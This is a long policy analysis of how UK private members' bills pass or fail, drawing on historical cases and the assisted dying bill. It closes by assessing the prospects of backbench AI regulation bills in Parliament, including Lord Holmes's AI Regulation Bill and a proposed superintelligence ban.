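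Walker deliberately offered bills no protection at report stage. He wanted sponsors to have the months between second reading and report to negotiate with ministers, and he thought a bill deserved to fail if its sponsor could not make it acceptable to the government. His plan would therefore have helped MPs with a good idea but a badly drafted bill much more than MPs whose aim the government rejected.

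He presented another report in October 2016, three days before the Turing debate. The Procedure Committee published the government's response the following January in its *1st Special Report* (2017). Nearly ten years later, Hannah White, who runs the Institute for Government, wrote in The House article *Parliament failed to take a decision on assisted dying* that "nothing has been done to change the system".

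Reform faces much the same obstacles as a backbench bill. The House has to vote to change its standing orders, and ministers control most of the time available for such a vote. Docherty suggested asking the Backbench Business Committee for a day instead. That could work for some changes, but Standing Order No. 14 cannot be changed on backbench days.

### The case against making it easier

Governments usually answer that the present rules work for a bill with real support. Lidington told MPs in 2016 that a bill with "genuine majority support" had a decent chance of becoming law, and that no bill should become law without it. Campbell argued similarly in 2026 that "it does not matter what the Government of the day say" if most MPs want a bill and vote to end the debate.

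That is true of the first bill on a Friday if its supporters turn up, but not of the later stages. George had his majority in 2014 and still lost the bill, as Campbell reminded him later in the same speech. Walker told the Procedure Committee's witnesses in January 2016 that, according to the clerks, about 98% of the private members' bills then becoming law were handouts. The figure came from a private briefing and may be rough, but if it is close to right, hardly any MPs were getting their own ideas into law by winning over a majority.

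Rees-Mogg made a better argument for keeping these bills hard to pass. He said that voters give a government a mandate, while an MP who wins a lottery gains the right to introduce "a Bill, not an Act". He thought 100 votes a modest requirement for closing a debate, since it is only two thirteenths of the House. D'Arcy called the threshold a "rather good rough-and-ready test" of whether a proposal should bind everyone in the country. Sir Edward Leigh, a Conservative on the committee, suggested lowering it to 40, the number of MPs the House needs for a valid vote. Docherty wanted a simple majority to be enough once that minimum was met.

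Rees-Mogg nevertheless supported a guaranteed vote, because he wanted the process to be more open rather than easier. The change seems unlikely to produce a large number of new laws, since the committee's plan guaranteed at most seven votes a session and opponents could win any of them by outnumbering the supporters. Leigh suspected that governments objected for a more practical reason. They would have to bring junior ministers and their aides to Westminster on Fridays to defeat a bill, when a few long speeches are now enough to block it.

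The proposal to let a committee choose bills on merit raised different worries. Valerie Vaz, speaking for Labour in October 2016, noted that the Backbench Business Committee had five members from the governing party, two from Labour and one from the SNP, and asked whether the government would end up controlling the choice. Another MP asked how the committee could tell real cross-party support from a well-organised campaign. Natzler was uneasy about a related idea, requiring sponsors to sign up 20 supporters from each side. He thought MPs had a right to put an unpopular cause to the House and lose, and gave same-sex marriage 20 years earlier as an example.

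A bill on a new risk may look eccentric when an MP first proposes it, and a selection committee would probably favour bills on subjects that MPs already understood. The lottery gives sponsors of unusual bills the same poor odds as everyone else.

### The debate reopens

Parliament returned to the subject in 2025, largely because of the assisted dying bill. Ruth Fox, the director of the Hansard Society, reminded MPs in the Modernisation Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the government had shelved the earlier reforms. She found it odd that an MP's ability to legislate depended on numbers from a fishbowl, and suggested a committee to sift bills and give time to those most likely to win support. When she said the public did not understand the procedure, Lucy Powell, then Leader of the House and chair of the Modernisation Committee, replied that she didn't think many people in Parliament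 did either. Soon afterwards an article on PoliticsHome urged the Modernisation Committee to make reform a priority.

On 8 June 2026 MPs debated a petition with more than 114,000 signatures that called for bills backed by MPs and the public to have time to complete all their stages. The debate was in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where no votes take place. Westminster Brief's *Progression of Bills through Parliament* (2026) covers the first part of the debate. Lewis Atkinson, the Labour MP who opened it, argued that MPs could explain a decision to their constituents but not a failure to reach one. A former whip who had been in charge of Fridays in 2009 and 2010 admitted that he would still struggle to explain some of the procedure.

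Others thought the procedure had worked as it should. One opponent of the assisted dying bill said its supporters had gambled by using a private member's bill, which everyone knew could run out of time. Dame Meg Hillier, a senior Labour MP, complained that the bill had reached the Commons very fast and had not been scrutinised in draft, as such a large change needed to be. Francis added that his committee had worked without an assessment of the bill's effects on equality or human rights. Guaranteed votes and shorter debates would not solve these problems and might make them worse.

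Campbell, the Leader of the House, acknowledged that MPs often aim to talk until 2.30 pm and that "sometimes the Government of the day help". He said that the more he looked at private members' bills, the less sure he was that they were fit for purpose, but he did not promise any changes. He said that a vote at the end of a time-limited second reading would be "novel", and he worried about cutting short debates on matters of conscience. He thought MPs should consider whether a private member's bill was the right way to deal with such large questions.

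Campbell did say that the Modernisation Committee was looking at when the House debates these bills and for how long. Its inquiry into debates had begun only in March, and the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Modernisation* called the committee's general pace "unhurried". Campbell also believed that the Procedure Committee was examining the subject again, but none of the six current inquiries it listed that summer was about private members' bills.

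### Would a guaranteed vote help an AI bill?

Suppose an AI safety bill is debated first on a Friday, and 90 MPs turn up to support it and ten to stop it. Under the present rules, the ten can talk it out, because 90 votes are not enough for a closure. If a vote were guaranteed, the bill would pass second reading by 90 votes to ten. A guaranteed vote makes the most difference when a bill has some committed supporters and only a few opponents.

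Suppose the government tells its MPs to vote against the bill. It can normally rely on well over 100 ministers and ministerial aides, who would have to resign or risk dismissal if they voted for it. If 120 of them turn up and vote against the bill, it loses by 130 votes to 90. To win, its sponsor would need at least 41 more supporters, and the government could respond by calling in more of its backbenchers. A government with a majority will win unless a large number of its backbenchers rebel.

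A bill could win a vote and still be stopped later. Docherty gave the example of Conservative MP Harriett Baldwin's bill to set up a commission on whether Scottish MPs should vote on English laws. The Conservative and Labour front benches both opposed it, and government whips had persuaded many MPs to stay away, so she had too few supporters for a valid vote. But a minister and his Labour counterpart voted against the bill, which brought the numbers up to the minimum, and it passed. They then had to stop it at report stage. The Procedure Committee's plan would have left bills just as exposed at that stage. Ministers could also have withheld a money resolution if an AI bill needed one. Jenny Chapman, a Labour member of the committee, said of an earlier bill on the health service that if 100 MPs had turned up for it, the government would have found another way to stop it later.

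The guarantee would not have covered most AI bills, because it applied only to the first bill on each of seven Fridays. A ten minute rule bill such as Alex Sobel's would still have been far down the list. The plan to let backbenchers choose four of the bills might have been more useful. Supporters of an AI bill could have spent a year building a cross-party group and then competed for one of those places, instead of hoping a supporter would win the ballot.

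Against a hostile government, the benefit of a guaranteed vote would have been a public record of how each MP voted. Walker wanted this above all. He said he did not mind if ministers used their votes to kill a bill, because they would then have to "dip their hands in the blood". Campaigners might find such a record useful, but it could also hurt them. When opponents talk a bill out, its supporters can still say that the House never rejected it, which they could not say after losing by 40 votes.

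## How have contested backbench bills become law?

Governments can use their control of the agenda to help backbench bills as well as block them. Ministers helped most of the contested private members' bills that became law, at the point where opponents would otherwise have used up the time for debate. The clearest exceptions came in 2019, when MPs took control of the timetable.

### Time from a sympathetic government

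In 1966 David Steel, a Liberal MP, came third in the ballot and used his place to introduce a bill to legalise abortion on certain grounds. MPs backed it in principle by 223 votes to 29. Leo Abse, a Labour MP who wanted to decriminalise sex between men, introduced his bill under the ten minute rule, as Alex Sobel later did. Abse won the opening vote by 244 to 100.

Opponents could still have talked out either bill at a later stage. Harold Wilson's Labour government was officially neutral, but Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, supported both reforms, and the Cabinet agreed to give them extra time. The House debated them through the night, so opponents could no longer win by speaking until a fixed hour. Abse's bill passed its third reading early on 4 July 1967 by 99 votes to 14. On an ordinary Friday, supporters would have needed 100 votes to force an end to the debate. Steel's bill passed ten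 days later by 167 to 83.

The arrangement suited ministers. Rutter and White explain in *The government has gone the wrong way about legislating on assisted dying* that a backbench bill let a government find out how many MPs wanted a reform, and help it pass if enough did. Abse's reform already had signs of support. An official committee under Sir John Wolfenden had recommended the change in 1957, and both Houses had voted for earlier bills.

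Governments rarely work this way now. McKee reports that Daniel Gover, an academic who studies these bills, regards the 1960s as exceptional. Ministers have since introduced their own bills on civil partnerships and same-sex marriage and given MPs a free vote. Research by Alex Brazier and Ruth Fox, cited by the Institute for Government, links the decline of large backbench reforms to this change. Ministers can therefore pass a controversial reform they want faster through a government bill, which leaves backbenchers with the reforms that ministers would rather not be responsible for.

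### Winning ministers over

Rosie Cooper, a Labour MP whose parents were deaf, came 20th out of 20 in the 2021 ballot. She introduced a bill to make British Sign Language an official language of the United Kingdom. It would also have created a council to promote the language and required public bodies to take account of the council's guidance. Governments had long argued that existing equality law was enough.

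Cooper negotiated with Chloe Smith, the Conservative minister for disabled people, and the government announced its support for a revised bill before its second reading in January 2022. The bill became law three months later.

The British Sign Language bill became narrower before it passed. The British Sign Language Act 2022 recognises the language in England, Wales and Scotland, but provides that this recognition does not affect any other law. Ministers must publish reports on how their departments use the language and issue guidance about it. The council proposed in the bill became an advisory body with no basis in statute. Deaf campaigners won the legal recognition they had sought for decades, but no new right that anyone could enforce in court.

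The bill was contested mainly in the sense that governments had resisted it for years. Once they stopped, nobody wanted to block it, so its place in the ballot hardly mattered. Lord Holmes of Richmond took it through the Lords and later introduced his own bill to regulate AI.

### Outvoting the government

Theresa May's Conservative government had no majority of its own when MPs passed the first of the two Brexit Acts of 2019. The bill, from the Labour MP Yvette Cooper, required the prime minister to ask the House to approve a request for more time before the UK left the European Union. On 3 April, MPs voted by 312 to 311 for a timetable that took the bill through all its Commons stages in one day. It passed its third reading by 313 to 312.

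Boris Johnson had replaced May by September and was threatening to leave without a deal. MPs used an emergency debate to take control of the next day's business, by 328 votes to 301. Twenty-one Conservatives voted against Johnson, and he expelled them from the parliamentary party. The following day the Commons passed a bill from Hilary Benn, another Labour MP, which required the prime minister to request a delay unless MPs had approved either a deal or a no-deal exit by 19 October. The government's supporters in the Lords tried to hold the bill up but gave in after midnight, and it became law on 9 September.

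Both bills were short and had one purpose, and a fixed date for Brexit gave MPs a reason to act that week. Their sponsors already had a majority and knew fairly precisely who would support them, because MPs had spent months voting on Brexit.

### A majority that ran out of time

The assisted dying bill of 2024 had almost every advantage a contested backbench bill can have, except active support from ministers. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives if two doctors and an expert panel approved. Its sponsor, the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater, had come first in the ballot. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had promised the broadcaster Esther Rantzen that MPs would get a vote. The public was in favour by 61% to 14%, according to polling in More in Common's *Assisted Dying*.

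The government stayed neutral on Leadbeater's bill, and MPs gave it a second reading in a free vote on 29 November 2024, by 330 to 275. Ministers still helped the bill by moving its money resolution, which the House agreed on 22 January 2025, according to England and Fox's (2025) briefing on the amendment process. Leadbeater later praised the "fantastic support" she had received from civil servants and the government's drafters.

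Fox and England, in *The Assisted Dying Bill*, found that critics who said Parliament was rushing were right about the bill's preparation but not about the debate. Leadbeater had only 67 days to get the bill drafted. But the committee heard 50 witnesses, after MPs agreed for the first time to let a committee on a private member's bill take oral evidence. It sat for 88 hours, about three times as long as the House spent on all 49 private members' bills that became law in the previous parliament.

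The bill was also much longer than its predecessors. It started with 43 clauses and had 55 by the end of committee, compared with seven in the Abortion Act. It created a new public body and nine criminal offences, and it left much of the detail to ministers, giving them 34 powers to make further rules.

The Commons passed the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill by 314 votes to 291 on 20 June 2025. Peers debated its principle over two days in September, and a select committee took evidence before the main committee stage began in November. Peers tabled more than 1,200 amendments. The Lords added extra sitting days, but the session ended in spring 2026 with the bill still in committee after 14 days, according to the Institute for Government.

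Supporters saw this as obstruction by an unelected House, while opponents saw it as proper scrutiny of a dangerous bill. It was probably some of both. The bill had 55 clauses and medical bodies had serious doubts about it, so peers had plenty to debate in good faith, and anyone who wanted to use up the time could do so without making it obvious.

### How the Parliament Acts might have applied

Supporters had one way round the Lords, which was to pass the same bill again under the Parliament Acts. England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, set out the conditions, and the bill had already met those for the first session:

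- The Commons must send the bill to the Lords at least a month before the session ends. MPs had done so in June 2025.
- The Lords must reject it. Failing to finish a bill before the end of the session counts as rejection.
- In the next session, the Commons must pass an identical bill. At least a year must separate the first second reading from the final third reading, which in this case meant any date after 29 November 2025.
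- The Commons must again send the bill to the Lords at least a month before the session ends, and the Lords must reject it again.
- The Speaker must certify that the bill has met all the conditions.

Parliament has used the Parliament Acts procedure seven times since 1911, always for government bills. Humanists UK (2026), which campaigned for assisted dying, points out that the Commons voted down an attempt to restrict the procedure in 1911. Right To Life UK, which campaigned against assisted dying, warned that using the Acts on a backbench bill would be "politically explosive and divisive", but did not base its case on their wording.

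The campaigners in favour seem to have been right about the law, but in practice a backbencher would still have needed help from ministers, because an MP who sponsors a bill cannot normally table the motions that set its timetable. The sponsor would have had to get an unamended text through on the usual Fridays or persuade the House to add more of them. According to England and Fox, if MPs voted for the bill again, the government would arguably have a constitutional duty to provide time for it, even while remaining neutral on assisted dying. Two earlier attempts to bring back an identical bill through the ballot had failed, one on a European Union referendum and the other on hunting trophies.

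The requirement for identical text also meant that MPs could not correct faults in the bill themselves. They could attach "suggested amendments", which would take effect only if the Lords agreed to them. The Commons has formally proposed such amendments twice, and the Lords have never accepted one.

The Parliament Acts would do little for an AI bill that ministers oppose, because the bill would normally fail in the Commons first. They also do not cover bills that start in the Lords, as Lord Holmes's did.

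### The defeat of September 2026

Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, came second in the May 2026 ballot and reintroduced the bill on 17 June. Andrew George, the Liberal Democrat whose housing bill the coalition had blocked in 2014, came fourth. Campaigners had hoped for his help too, but he declined.

Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, wrote to all ministers on 28 August, telling them they could vote however they wished (Burnham (2026), in *Assisted Dying*, a published minute). He also asked them to stay out of the public debate. On 11 September, after four hours of speeches, MPs rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. Burnham did not vote because he did not want to "unduly influence the debate", according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

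Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, compares the three votes by party. Counts differ slightly between sources, but the trend is clear (votes for the bill come first):

| Vote | All MPs | Labour | Conservative | Liberal Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, second reading | 330–275 | 234–147 | 23–92 | 61–11 |
| June 2025, third reading | 314–291 | 224–160 | 20–92 | 56–15 |
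| September 2026, second reading | 270–286 | 191–155 | 17–90 | 52–17 |

Between the last two votes, support fell by 44 and opposition by five. Labour accounted for 33 of the 44 lost votes. Nugent estimates that the number of Labour MPs who did not vote rose from about 20 to more than 50, and concludes that absence rather than opposition defeated the bill. That is a fair reading of the change between the last two votes, although opposition had grown by 16 between the first two. The totals also do not show individual changes of mind. Janet Daby, a Labour MP, switched from supporting the bill to opposing it.

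Nugent suspects that keeping the text identical lost the bill votes. Several MPs said they were voting on this bill, not on the principle. Ashley Dalton, a Labour MP with incurable cancer, said that none of the professional bodies that would have to deliver it would attest that it was safe or workable. Edwards could have tried to answer these objections by rewriting the bill, but it would then have lost the protection of the Parliament Acts, and peers could have let it run out of time again.

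The defeat also ended the sequence of two successive sessions, so a future bill would have to start again. Before the first vote in 2024, Rutter and White had warned that "hasty legislation may end up meaning no legislation". They thought the government should have started with a review, as Margaret Thatcher's did in the 1980s when it asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine assisted conception. The laws that followed have been widely accepted. After the 2026 defeat, the Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* again called for more preparation.

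### A checklist for an AI safety bill

Hannah White wrote in PoliticsHome that the fate of private members' bills depends far less on merit than on luck in the ballot, government support and parliamentary time. The cases above suggest a few more factors. The last column shows how a bill to restrict the most advanced AI, opposed by ministers, stood on each factor in late 2026.

| Condition | Abortion, 1967 | Sign language, 2022 | Brexit, 2019 | Assisted dying, 2024–26 | AI safety bill |
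|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the queue | 3rd in ballot | 20th in ballot | Outside the queue | 1st, then 2nd | Poor, but fixable |
| Government stance | Neutral, gave time | In favour | Against | Neutral | Poor |
| Length and cost | Short | Short and cheap | Short | Long, with a new public body | Depends on design |
| Cross-party majority | Large | Nobody objected | Tiny, then larger | Won twice, then lost | Poor |
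| Organised opposition | Strong | Little | The government | Strong | Probably strong |
| Matter of conscience | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Not at present |

The place in the queue is the easiest of these to improve. If 20 of the 485 MPs in the 2026 ballot had agreed beforehand to use any high place for an AI bill, the chance of at least one of them coming in the top seven would have been about one in four. With 70 MPs, it would have been about two in three. But each would have to give up whatever else they wanted to do with a high place, which most MPs never win. A high place also guarantees only a debate, and Leadbeater failed from first place although Cooper succeeded from last.

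The government's stance matters much more. These bills overcame ministers' opposition only in 2019, when the government had no majority. Labour has about 404 of the 650 seats, based on the party totals in Ayes and Noes' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), an online record of the September vote. To outvote a united government on an AI bill, more than 80 Labour MPs would have to join every opposition MP who takes part in votes. According to Stan's article on the proposed superintelligence ban, 70 lawmakers supported it. Even if all of them were MPs, they would be 30 short of the 100 needed to close a debate on a Friday.

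AI campaigners face an awkward choice over how long to make a bill. A ban can be short, but someone still has to define the banned systems and inspect the companies that might be building them. A bill that sets all this out in detail starts to resemble Leadbeater's, with a new regulator and a need for a money resolution. If the bill leaves the detail to ministers, opponents can say that MPs don't know what they are voting for, and the ban would depend on a government that never wanted it.

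A ban would also face different opponents. Churches, medical colleges and disability campaigners, rather than ministers, led the case against assisted dying. AI companies and their investors would have obvious reasons to resist a ban, and they could take their objections to a government that already shares some of them. They might therefore not need to rely on amendments in the Lords, where the assisted dying bill attracted 1,200.

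A more modest bill would score far better, such as one requiring ministers to report to Parliament every year on the risks from the most capable AI systems and their response to those risks. The bill would be short and cost little, and ministers might accept it for the same reasons they accepted Cooper's. It would give MPs a regular occasion to ask about dangerous systems, though it would not stop anyone from building one.

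### Could AI become a free-vote issue?

There is no fixed list of conscience issues. Burnham's minute shows how a government treats an issue as one of conscience in practice. The prime minister set aside collective responsibility, the convention that ministers publicly support government policy, for a single bill. Other parties decide for themselves whether to tell their MPs how to vote. Prime ministers have also relaxed collective responsibility for political reasons. Harold Wilson in 1975 and David Cameron in 2016 let ministers campaign on either side of referendums on Europe because their parties were divided.

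There is a reasonable case for free votes on AI as well. Support for restrictions does not have to follow party lines, and how much risk of catastrophe a company may impose on everyone else is a moral question. MPs have had free votes on new technology before, on embryo research in 1990 and 2008 and on mitochondrial donation in 2015.

Even if people disagree about AI mainly because they make different predictions about it, that isn't a very convincing reason to treat it as a matter of expertise rather than conscience. Much of the September debate on assisted dying was also about predictions, such as whether a doctor can tell that a patient has six months to live. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, said he was wrong as often as he was right.

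The bigger obstacle is how much the government cares about the result. Burnham promised that the government would implement assisted dying if Parliament legalised it. He could accept either outcome because neither would have upset the rest of his programme. A ban on superintelligence could affect investment, defence and relations with the United States, so few prime ministers would agree to carry out whatever MPs decided. A free vote therefore seems unlikely unless the Cabinet splits over AI or the question is narrower, such as whether people may create AI systems that might be able to suffer.

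A free vote stops the whips from working against a bill, but it also means they do not bring its supporters to Westminster. When the assisted dying bill lost by 16 votes in September 2026, 92 MPs did not vote.

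## Which AI bills have British backbenchers introduced, and how far did they get?

Since 2023, MPs and peers have introduced at least nine private members' bills about AI or closely related software. None had become law by early December 2026. Two passed the House of Lords, but the Commons debated neither. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed another, which was unsuccessful in the Lords ballot.

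| Bill | Sponsor and route | Aim | Furthest stage | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) | Mick Whitley, Labour; ten minute rule, 2023 | Protect workers when employers use AI | Commons first reading, May 2023 | Lapsed with the session |
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation), first version | Lord Holmes, Conservative; Lords, 2023 | Create an AI Authority and general rules for businesses | Lords third reading, May 2024 | Lost at the general election |
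| Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offence) | Baroness Owen, Conservative; Lords, 2024 | Criminalise making sexual images of people without consent | Lords second reading, December 2024 | Peers pursued its aim through a government bill |
| Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems | Lord Clement-Jones, Liberal Democrat; Lords ballot, 2024 | Control automated decisions by public bodies | Passed the Lords, February 2025 | Lapsed without a Commons debate |
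| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation), second version | Lord Holmes; Lords, 2025 | As before | Lords first reading, March 2025 | Lapsed with the session |
| Bill on the AI Security Institute | Lord Tarassenko, crossbench; Lords ballot, 2026 | Make the government's AI testing body independent | None | Lost in the draw |
| Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) | Damian Hinds, Conservative; Commons ballot, 2026 | Make web-scraping software identify itself | Second reading listed for 16 October 2026 | Not law |
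| Ban on superintelligent AI | Alex Sobel, Labour; ten minute rule, 2026 | Stop anyone building it | Commons first reading, September 2026 | Not law; ministers oppose it |
| Personal Data (Digital Twins) | Chi Onwurah, Labour; ten minute rule, 2026 | Regulate software that models a person's behaviour | Commons first reading, 2026 | Not law |
| Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) | Dawn Butler, Labour; Commons, 2026 | Require consent to imitate a person's face or voice | Commons first reading, 2026 | Not law |

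Only Sobel's and Tarassenko's proposals are mainly about safety from the most powerful AI. Holmes's two bills include safety among several principles for AI in general. The other six deal with harms from technology already in use, such as unfair decisions at work or fake sexual images. These harms have identifiable victims, and often an organised group to speak for them. Trade unions had an obvious interest in Whitley's bill, and newspaper publishers worked with Hinds on his.

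### What Lord Holmes proposed

Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced his first bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He thought the summit's focus on safety was understandable, but he wanted Parliament to deal with the ways AI was already affecting people, often without their knowledge. One of his examples was a job applicant who is rejected by an AI system at the shortlisting stage and has no obvious regulator to complain to.

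UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* contains the text, which has nine clauses. Holmes went through them one by one at second reading on 22 March 2024, in a debate that Hansard records. The main ones covered:

- **An AI Authority.** This would be a small body that checked whether existing regulators and laws could cope with AI, and pointed out the gaps.
- **Principles.** The Authority would have to follow principles such as safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. Holmes took many of them from the Conservative government's own 2023 white paper, which had left them voluntary.
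- **Sandboxes.** Businesses could try out new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, as British financial firms had done since 2016.
- **Responsible officers.** Organisations using AI would give someone the job of making sure that they used it safely, ethically and without bias.
- **Transparency.** Developers would report to the Authority any third-party data and intellectual property they used, and businesses would label products and services that involved AI.

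Another clause required public consultation, which Holmes called probably the most important part of the bill. He wanted government consultations on AI to attract millions of responses.

Clause 1 of the bill required the Secretary of State to create the Authority by regulations, and ministers would also have set any offences and fines later by regulations. A government that disliked the bill could therefore have carried it out half-heartedly. The Authority would have cost public money, so the bill would probably have needed a money resolution in the Commons.

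The bill offered little specific to the most powerful AI. The Authority would have monitored risks across the economy, and Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* mentions a role in accrediting AI auditors. But none of the nine clauses singled out the most capable models or required developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it. When Holmes relaunched the bill, he made the case for it in *AI Regulation Report* (2025) through the examples of eight people, including a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a teenager and a transplant patient. None of the examples concerned a runaway superintelligence.

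### A warm debate and an early election

Peers from all sides praised the bill in March 2024 but wanted different things from it. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, had searched the government's AI policy papers without finding a list of Britain's regulators and what each covered. He called the bill a "heroic first shot" and hoped the search for gaps would survive even if the rest did not. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, liked the bill's simplicity but was wary of creating another large regulator. He suggested independent self-regulation instead.

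Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, asked the government to give the bill parliamentary time. He thought it was incoherent for Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to describe AI as an existential threat but see no need for a new regulator.

Viscount Camrose, the minister, expressed "reservations", which in the Lords usually means opposition. He made several arguments:

- Existing regulators could apply the white paper's principles at once, and the government had set aside £10 million to improve their AI skills.
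- A unit inside his department could co-ordinate them without a new law.
- Compulsory responsible officers could quickly become a burden out of proportion to the risk from most uses of AI.
- Nobody had yet shown that labelling AI content would work at scale.
- A law passed too early might not reduce the risks, and might soon be out of date.

Camrose and Holmes disagreed mostly about timing. Camrose accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on the most capable AI, and he expected to give regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles after a trial period. Holmes had asked what ministers thought they would learn in the next year that they did not already know, and he didn't get much of an answer.

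Labour's front bench, then in opposition, welcomed the bill's principles but did not commit to its text. Its spokesperson told peers that a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay", and that it would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI models.

The bill passed its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024. The latest version in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) is the one Holmes introduced, so peers passed it without amendment, although he had told them that his definition of AI was deliberately broad and that they should debate it. The Lords had approved the idea of an AI law but had done little of the detailed work it would need.

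Twelve days later Sunak called a general election, and the bill fell when Parliament dissolved. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. It was still at first reading when the session ended more than a year later, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage.

The Clement-Jones bill suggests that the first version would have failed even if the election had not cut short its time.

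### Automated decisions in the public sector

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced his bill on 9 September 2024. It would have required public authorities to assess the likely impact of software that makes or influences their decisions, and to meet transparency standards for that software. The bill dealt with problems such as a council's software wrongly flagging someone for benefit fraud.

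Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024) reports that the bill had its second reading in December 2024, skipped its committee stage in January and passed the Lords on 7 February 2025. More than a year of the session remained, but the bill got no further than first reading in the Commons. By then it was queued behind MPs' own bills, and the government did not need it.

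Lord Leong, who had moved from the opposition front bench to the whips' office, answered for the government. He said government departments already had to publish records of their algorithms under an official transparency standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] Debate*. He admitted progress had been slow for some time. Departments had published 14 records in December and another ten in the week before he spoke.

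This was a reasonable answer on transparency, since most of the benefit comes from publishing the records, whether or not a statute requires it. It was weaker on the rest of the bill, because publishing a record lets people know that a department uses an algorithm but doesn't make the department think about the harm beforehand, as an impact assessment should. Ministers can also drop a policy much more easily than they can repeal an Act.

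### Work, web scraping and digital copies

Mick Whitley, then the Labour MP for Birkenhead, introduced the earliest bill in the table, on 17 May 2023. He wanted employers to consult workers and trade unions before bringing in AI, and better protection against discrimination by algorithms. The ten minute rule bill lapsed when the session ended that October.

Damian Hinds's bill had a better chance because he had won a place in the ballot. AI companies copy material from websites using automated software, often called bots or crawlers, and some operators do not identify themselves. Hinds, a former Conservative minister, worked with the News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, on a bill to make operators say who they are, give contact details and explain what they want the material for. A website's owner could then turn away a company that refused to pay.

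The demand for transparency about crawlers was fairly modest. Two weeks before Hinds presented his bill, the association's chairman told the Lords that such transparency fell "well short of proper regulation" but would help publishers use the copyright law they already had. It would be hard to enforce, because a company that already disguises its bots might keep doing so.

In June 2026, Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues* identified the government's support as central to the bill's progress. The House was due to consider the bill on Friday 16 October 2026. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that senior figures from eight national newspapers asked Andy Burnham that day to support it. They complained that much of the debate about AI "fixates on distant, existential risks" when bots were already causing harm. Burnham could have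 adopted the bill or introduced a similar one. It is unclear how far the House got with it that Friday.

Chi Onwurah is one of two Labour MPs who have also tried to protect people from software that copies them. Her *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) aims to regulate digital twins and give people rights over the data the software holds about them. Digital twins here are programs that use someone's personal data to predict their preferences or behaviour. For example, a shop could use one to work out how much a customer would pay, without showing the customer the prediction.

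Dawn Butler's bill would require a person's consent before anyone used AI to generate their likeness, including their voice. Butler (2026) explains in *It’s Time the Law Caught Up With AI* that victims could sue, that making or sharing an unauthorised likeness could be a crime, and that AI providers would have duties to deal with misuse. She asked the government to adopt her proposals, which is a more realistic aim than passing them as a private member's bill.

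These bills could make AI companies more accountable, but they would do little to prevent a disaster caused by a very capable system. Butler lists ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, as one of the organisations she works with, so the two causes can share supporters. The newspapers' letter shows the causes can also compete for ministers' attention.

### The AI bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the government used the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out its programme for the session, to say it would seek to establish suitable legislation. But its list of bills did not include one on AI.

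Labour's promise was narrower than Holmes's bill and more relevant to catastrophic risk. It would have applied only to the few companies building the most advanced systems, while Holmes's rules would have affected a bank that used AI to assess loans. A backbencher could reasonably have supported either without the other.

Ministers gradually stopped talking about the promise. When an MP asked in June 2025 when they planned to bring forward proposals, Chris Bryant, a technology minister, replied that they would do so "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The following January, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, declined in a written answer to speculate about future legislation, and wrote that the government wanted to regulate nearly all AI systems "at the point of use" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).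 This means the medical regulator would deal with AI in medicine and the financial regulators with AI in banking.

In his February 2026 paper *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes complained that this left some areas without a competent regulator and people with few ways to challenge a decision. He cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, that 89% of the public favoured an independent regulator.

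The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses in any sector test new products in sandboxes, but it did not mention an AI bill. Sandboxes were the part of Holmes's plan that businesses would like most. Clement-Jones feared that ministers would use successful trials to permanently remove some legal protections.

### The debate of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Holmes asked the government whether there was a case for an AI bill covering all sectors. He used a Question for Short Debate, which lets other peers speak briefly before a minister replies. The debate took place in Grand Committee, where peers meet away from the main chamber and do not vote. Sixteen peers spoke between Holmes and the minister, most for about two minutes, according to Westminster Brief's text of the debate.

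Most of them wanted some kind of legislation but disagreed about what it should do. Lord Harper, a Conservative, favoured a short law that would require existing regulators to apply common principles and would not create a new regulator. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on embryology, followed by a full consultation. Lord McNally proposed that a committee of both Houses examine a draft bill. One opponent argued that more rules would favour large companies over small ones, because large companies can afford compliance departments.

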